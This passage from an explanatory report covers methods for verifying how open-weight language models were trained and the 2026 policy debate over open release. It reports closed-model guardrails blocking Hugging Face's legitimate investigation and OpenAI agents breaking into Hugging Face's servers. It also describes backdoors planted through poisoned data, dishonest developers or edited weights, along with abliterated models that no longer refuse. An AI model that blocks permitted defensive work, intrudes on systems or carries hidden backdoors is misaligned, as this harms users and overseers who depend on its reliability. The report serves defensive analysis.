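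Replaying all 80,957 steps on one such machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to share the work. To be sure of catching tampering, the auditors would have to replay nearly every step. If a developer had slipped extra documents into ten steps, auditors who replayed 1,000 steps at random would have only about a 12% chance of replaying any of those ten.

Training this way was about five times slower than with ordinary software, which is one reason OPEN-1B was trained on only a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. DeepSeek-R1 has over 400 times as many parameters as OPEN-1B, and Zingg and colleagues consider verifiable training still too inefficient for the most capable models.

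The software library that does OPEN-1B's arithmetic is proprietary, so Thompson's problem arises again. An auditor who replays a step with the same library would repeat anything hidden in it. Wheeler's approach would require a second, independently written library that follows the same rounding rules. Gensyn's report provides the tools for an audit but doesn't describe one completed by outsiders.

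### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. To prove how a model was trained, the developer first publishes cryptographic commitments that fix the data and weights without revealing them. The developer then turns every calculation in the training run into equations and produces a short proof that the hidden numbers satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that would almost certainly fail if the developer had used an example from outside the approved data, skipped an update or changed a setting.

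A proof of training would be the strongest evidence, because users wouldn't have to trust an auditor. But producing one takes an enormous amount of computation. When Sun, Bai and colleagues wrote *zkDL* (2023), they knew of no earlier proof of training that could handle networks with a million parameters. Reports since then vary widely on how much computation is needed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that zkDL can prove one pass through the data in under a minute for image networks with tens of millions of parameters.

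Kaizen, a later system, combines the proofs of successive training steps into a single short one. For a network with 10 million parameters and 16 images per step, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needed about 15 minutes per step, while Srivastava and colleagues report 22. Even at 15 minutes, one pass over the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take more than a month.

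Proving how a model was fine-tuned is easier than proving how its base model was trained. *VeriLoRA* claims the first such proof for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The proof could show that a fine-tune used only the stated data, but the base model might still contain a backdoor.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove the full training of a large language model, so in their method the developer instead proves how the finished model scores on a test. The developer first commits to the weights, and an auditor then chooses the test text. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking the proof took under half a second. This is useful for a closed model, because the developer can't adjust the weights after seeing the test. Anyone who has downloaded a model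 can run the test themselves and doesn't need the proof. The score also gives no information about what was in the training data.

### Chips that sign the record

A developer can also train the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. When the training program starts, the hardware computes a hash of its code. The program then records hashes of the data it reads and the weights it produces. The chip signs a report of these hashes with a secret key that its manufacturer has certified, and users compare them with hashes of the published files.

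A large dataset doesn't fit into protected memory, so someone could change it on the disk while the program is running. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by hashing each example as the program reads it. The combined hash is the same whatever order the examples come in. The method slowed common operations by less than 11% on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

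*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the protection can now cover several GPUs and the connections between them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that running a finished model this way is under 7% slower with 8 billion parameters and almost no slower with 70 billion. Training is harder. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most of today's environments protect only the main processor, and that full-scale training inside one is often impractical. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers have shown attested training to be viable only for small models and fine-tuning.

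Users of this method have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its chips. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the guarantees no longer hold if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their analysis. This exclusion is a serious gap if the developer is the suspect, because the developer may own the machines.

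### What a perfect record would miss

None of this evidence stops a malicious user, who needs only the finished model. It affects the other adversaries differently, depending on how they plant the backdoor:

| Evidence | Altered copy | Poisoned web pages | Insider | Dishonest developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed hash of the weights | Exposes it | No help | No help | No help |
| Published data and code | No help | Helps if a reviewer finds the pages | Helps if a reviewer finds the change | No help if it secretly used other data |
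| Proof that the published data and code produced the weights | Exposes it | Helps if a reviewer finds the pages | Exposes edited weights and secret data | Exposes edited weights and secret data |

The proof in the last row would be valuable against the undetectable backdoors that cryptographers have designed. One requires the attacker to tamper with the random numbers used in training, and another requires the attacker to edit the finished weights. In OPEN-1B, all the random numbers come from a published procedure with the starting value 42, so replaying the training would expose either change.

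But if the published data contain poisoned documents, even a perfect record only shows that the developer trained on them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore claim to detect only backdoors planted with undisclosed data. Their dataset contains 332.2 million documents, mostly web pages from existing public collections. Gensyn relied largely on the filtering already done for those collections.

Reading one document a minute, a person would need about 2,800 years of full-time work to read all the documents. If 250 were poisoned, roughly the number that was enough in earlier experiments, a team that read a million at random would have about a 53% chance of coming across at least one. Reading that many would take one person about eight years, and the reader would still have to recognise the document as poisoned.

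Software can search the whole dataset for a known phrase, but an inspector looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't know what phrase to search for. Zingg and colleagues think the training datasets of the most capable models are too large to inspect in enough depth, even with automated tools. An inspector who finds poisoned documents may not be able to tell whether the developer planted them or collected them by accident.

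Zingg and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's control over the data instead. The developer could publish a hash of a large dataset, then use a public source of random numbers to select which documents to train on and in what order. A dishonest developer might have to add more poisoned documents to ensure that enough were selected, which could make them easier to find. Nobody yet knows how well this would work or how much it would harm the model's performance.

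### What outsiders can check in OLMo and Apertus

OLMo and Apertus are fully open, so outsiders can check more than they can with most models. Donaghy and colleagues ran a public version of OLMo 2 1B through standard tests before comparing it with their own model. Where the test format was the same, they got the scores its developer, Ai2, had published, including exactly 26.9 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. This check of Ai2's claims is useful, but it needed only the weights. Gensyn used the published recipe for a different purpose, adapting it to train OPEN-1B.

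Donaghy and colleagues note that neither model's training process is fully reproducible, so outsiders can't currently confirm that the published data produced either model's weights. Rerunning part of the training can provide an approximate check, but this check could miss a small amount of secret data.

Apertus also learned from text generated by other models. In its alignment stage, which trains the model to behave as its developers want, a language model helped score these generated answers against a document called the Swiss AI Charter. Zingg and colleagues cite evidence that a model can inherit traits from another model whose output it trains on. A full record would therefore have to cover those other models too, because a hidden behaviour might pass from one model to the next without leaving any sign in the published data that a reviewer would recognise.

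## What do supporters and critics of open release make of this?

Much of the recent argument about open release dates from July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* says K3 approaches the performance of the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, and American technology companies organised to oppose it.

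### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July the companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on Microsoft's website. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by 3 August. The signatories argue that open-source software proved transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and that open weights likewise let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They say closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but they think defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

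Nobody can read weights like source code, but this weakens the signatories' argument less than one might expect, because most of the work they describe, such as testing models and looking for weaknesses, only requires running the models. Their claim about fixing vulnerabilities is weaker, because a team that repairs its own copy does not fix the copies other people have.

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post for Anthropic, which had not signed. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are rarely the ones likely to misuse a model.

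But he disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He would require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and use the results to determine how risky open models are.

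Neither side offers much evidence about who gains more from open weights. The two sides are also partly discussing different dangers. The signatories emphasise flaws that outsiders could find in a model, whereas Amodei's example is a model that works as intended for someone who misuses it. His tests suit that danger, since examiners can measure whether a model helps with hacking or virology, but they would be much less useful for finding a backdoor with a rare trigger. He also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

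### Who stands to gain

Both sides have money at stake. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, most of the major technology companies behind the letter have business interests in open models. Microsoft and Google, for example, sell access to them. Many backers also want to limit the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies that use open models signed too, including DoorDash, which runs several Chinese ones.

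Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheaper Chinese models put pressure on its prices. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said this was never his goal. OpenAI signed the letter after first abstaining, but The Decoder cites a New York Times report that both OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

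These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't show which claims are wrong. A company could also sign the letter without trusting every open model. CrowdStrike signed it, although its researchers had reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code for some customers.

### An investigation that closed models refused

An incident from the same month illustrates the signatories' point about defenders. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face needed to reverse engineer the attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the guardrails on closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face then used open-weight models to help investigate.

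Hugging Face needed a capable model whose developer couldn't block the work, and it could benefit from that model without understanding any of the weights. A closed developer could offer vetted defenders a less restricted version, but a victim would ideally have that arrangement in place before the attack.

Critics can reply that attackers get the same freedom. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to stop refusing requests. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The Hugging Face case shows that open weights can help defenders, but one case isn't enough to establish that they help defenders more than attackers.

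Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed quietly neutral on open weights, as the blog's author has. He doubts that open release can last, but he expects the best closed models to remain about six months ahead, which would give some warning of dangerous abilities. If criminals start doing serious damage with open models, he expects governments to act quickly. He thinks the strongest objection is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning before a large one.

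### Which problems benefit from more eyes?

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) examines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. It draws on a framework by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in which the answer depends on how likely each side is to get the knowledge without publication, how well each can use it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes reach users.

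Releasing software openly usually helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers could often find a flaw anyway and patches are easy to write and deliver. Publishing a model's weights tells attackers much more than they could otherwise learn, and good fixes are harder to find. Seger and colleagues therefore tentatively conclude that open release favours attackers more for AI than for software, and that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first.

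Some critics of open release think the many-eyes argument has merit but applies to some problems more than others. More eyes help to find self-contained bugs, such as an interface glitch or a leak of user data. But a closed developer can get some of that help by paying outsiders to report such bugs, and can then easily fix them itself. When OpenAI tried a similar scheme for safety problems in ChatGPT, it received over 1,500 submissions, but few described problems it hadn't already noticed.

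Open release helps more with complex safety problems, such as unintended abilities that may surface only months after release. Nobody knows in advance what these problems look like or what triggers them, so having many people try different things makes finding them more likely. Some problems appear only after further training, so the people looking for them also need to be able to fine-tune the model.

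A backdoor is more like these complex problems than like a discrete bug. By this reasoning, backdoors are a good reason to let many people experiment with a model, even though current tools don't guarantee that they will succeed.

Seger and colleagues also thought that publishing the most capable models would do little for interpretability research, because its methods weren't yet mature enough to run on the largest models. This objection is much weaker now that Anthropic's researchers use such methods on Claude Opus. But they work for the company that holds the weights, and outsiders need permission to do the same with the most capable closed models.

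Seger and colleagues suggest alternatives to open release, including releasing a model in stages, letting vetted researchers download it, and building research APIs that allow deeper access. Supporters of open weights can reply that the developer still decides who gets access. Seger and colleagues share this concern and recommend that governments consider making audits compulsory.

### More dangerous than what?

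Kapoor and colleagues object to judging open models in isolation and propose estimating their marginal risk, which is the risk they add compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An open model that explains how a virus spreads, for instance, adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains it just as well.

One method for assessing the risk added by open models has six steps. Researchers first identify a threat, including who would carry it out and how. They then describe the risk and the defences that exist without open models. After that, they look for evidence that open models add to the risk. Finally, they consider how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

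Kapoor and colleagues applied this standard to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, including Seger and colleagues' treatment of cyberattacks. They claim only that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models increase the risk to society, not that the six were wrong.

The method sometimes counts against open release. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users can fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and anyone can then use the fine-tuned model. They found a low marginal risk for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but that was in February 2024, before an Anthropic model found flaws that people had missed for decades and Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network. That finding may no longer hold, and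 they said the risk would change as models improved.

They also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't assess dangers nobody has thought of. Someone deciding whether to publish a very capable model might care most about those dangers.

The method was designed to assess misuse, but the same comparison is useful for backdoors. A dishonest developer can put a backdoor in either an open or a closed model. Open release adds the risk that a third party will distribute an altered copy, but users can detect this by checking the copy against a signed hash. Open release also prevents the developer from secretly changing the model that people are already running. The risk of a hidden backdoor is therefore a strong reason not to trust an unknown developer, but a weaker reason to prefer that developer's closed model to its open one.

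### Where the comparison with software fails

Zingg and colleagues make the most detailed case against treating open models like open-source software. They compare software with fully open models, which should benefit most from openness, and find four differences. Outsiders can't rebuild a model to check it, developers can't easily patch it, its flaws can hurt people who never use it, and neither its weights nor its training data show clearly how it will behave.

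Even if outsiders could confirm that the published data produced the weights, they couldn't rule out a backdoor. If they found one, the developer would struggle to remove it from every copy.

Zingg and colleagues accept that research on open-weight models has produced much of what is known about language models' vulnerabilities and has helped to protect closed models too. But they think open release currently favours attackers who try to make a model do something its developer prohibited. Finding such attacks mostly takes computing power, and attackers may be more willing to pay for it because they profit directly. Some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones, so publishing one company's weights can make another company's model less safe.

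The difficulty of interpreting a model can also hinder attackers, who may not be able to predict exactly what poisoned data will do. But Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness does much to deter dishonest developers. Someone who publishes source code that doesn't match the program risks being caught by anyone who rebuilds it. A developer who misreports how it trained a model is much less likely to be caught, and users may trust the model more than they should because it looks transparent.

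They conclude that no level of openness is always best. If users want to run and adapt a model themselves and will add their own safeguards, publishing only the weights may be the best choice, because publishing the data and pipeline would add legal risk and help attackers. A closed model may be better for users with little technical knowledge. If a country requires a government audit, the developer could publish everything or give only the auditor access. In either case, the government shouldn't promise more than the audit can establish, because the auditor may have inspected data that the developer never used.

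The best reply to this argument is that no model on offer is as verifiable as good open-source software, so people have to choose between open and closed models, and Zingg and colleagues' own comparison of the two favours open models on trust. Customers of a closed model have to trust the developer to serve the model it advertises, to train it safely and not to change it for the worse later. People who run published weights know which model they have and can test it in more ways. Zingg and colleagues make a strong case that open models fall short of open-source software, but they don't claim that closed models are generally more trustworthy.

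Zingg and colleagues also expect their conclusions to change as tools improve. A good method for finding backdoors in training data, or a way to prove how a developer trained a large model, would make full openness much more valuable.

### Does holding the weights make an audit possible?

Semgrep and the flyingpenguin blog argued about a narrower version of this question. On 10 July, Semgrep wrote that people can barely predict a model's behaviour from its published weights. Companies can fall back on reverse engineering when a program comes from a doubtful source, but they have no such fallback for a model, so Semgrep called for independent auditors who could examine the data, filters and training stages.

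flyingpenguin agreed about the need for independent verification but rejected the reasoning. Reverse engineering is for people who don't have the source, the blog argues, whereas the main risk with models is that somebody has tampered with them. Every method of detecting this needs some kind of access, so holding the weights is what makes an audit possible. The blog adds that Semgrep overlooked a problem with closed models, which is that the provider can replace the weights without telling anyone. As an example, it claims that Anthropic admitted making three unannounced changes that affected the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026.

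Supporters and critics of open release contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Several detection methods do require the weights, as the blog flyingpenguin says, but access to the weights doesn't guarantee that the methods will work. The blog's main evidence is Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents, which reacts only once a trigger appears in a prompt.

Both sides end up asking for a reliable record of where a model came from, which published weights alone don't provide.

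### What the rules assume

The European Union's AI Act partially exempts open models from its obligations. Zingg and colleagues explain that this is meant to encourage open release, but warn that open models may get less scrutiny as a result. An exemption makes most sense if outsiders do the checks that the law doesn't require of the developer, but publishing the weights doesn't guarantee that they will.

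American policy has changed several times. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open models. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, published the report in July 2024 and recommended monitoring the risks instead of restricting open weights at that time. In January 2025 the department introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

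National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, within days of their release. Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. No government could have withdrawn published weights this way. Critics of open release see this as the danger, but it is also what attracts many foreign customers to open models.

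An executive order the same month created a voluntary programme for testing the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that on 4 August the White House told American companies the programme wouldn't cover Chinese open-weight models. The exclusion went against Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike. The government can still examine Chinese models, because anyone can download published weights, and CAISI had already tested several.

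Other measures target models because of the country they come from. In July, officials were considering sanctions, security warnings and liability for American companies that host Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* cites a source who said the administration might focus on possible backdoors and security flaws. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that an order made public in October banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems.

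On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. It warns that these models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* says the two committee chairmen want to ban Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

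Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, finds the report vague about specific risks and objects that any AI system may have security problems that are hard to detect. He argues that companies should allow for this wherever a model comes from, and the companies the committees questioned seem to do so. DoorDash, for instance, told the committees that it checks model files against hashes and treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.

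A ban based on a model's origin doesn't require anyone to inspect the weights. That makes it attractive if the developer is the suspect, because no current test can show that a capable developer's model is free of backdoors. But the ban still requires a reliable record of origin. The coding platform Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a customer who looked only at the name might not have known it had a Chinese base. A ban also wouldn't protect against poisoned web pages in an American developer's training data.

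China may start to restrict its models too. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in October the government proposed adding AI technologies to its export control list and immediately required exporters to register. It isn't yet clear what would count as exporting a model. If publishing weights counted, fewer new Chinese models might be open, but people could keep using those they had already downloaded.

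In the latest American step, officials met on 3 December with the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. External auditors could examine a model before the company publishes its weights, while it can still fix a flaw in every copy. But the companies at the meeting were SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the accord doesn't bind the Chinese developers whose open models started the argument in July.
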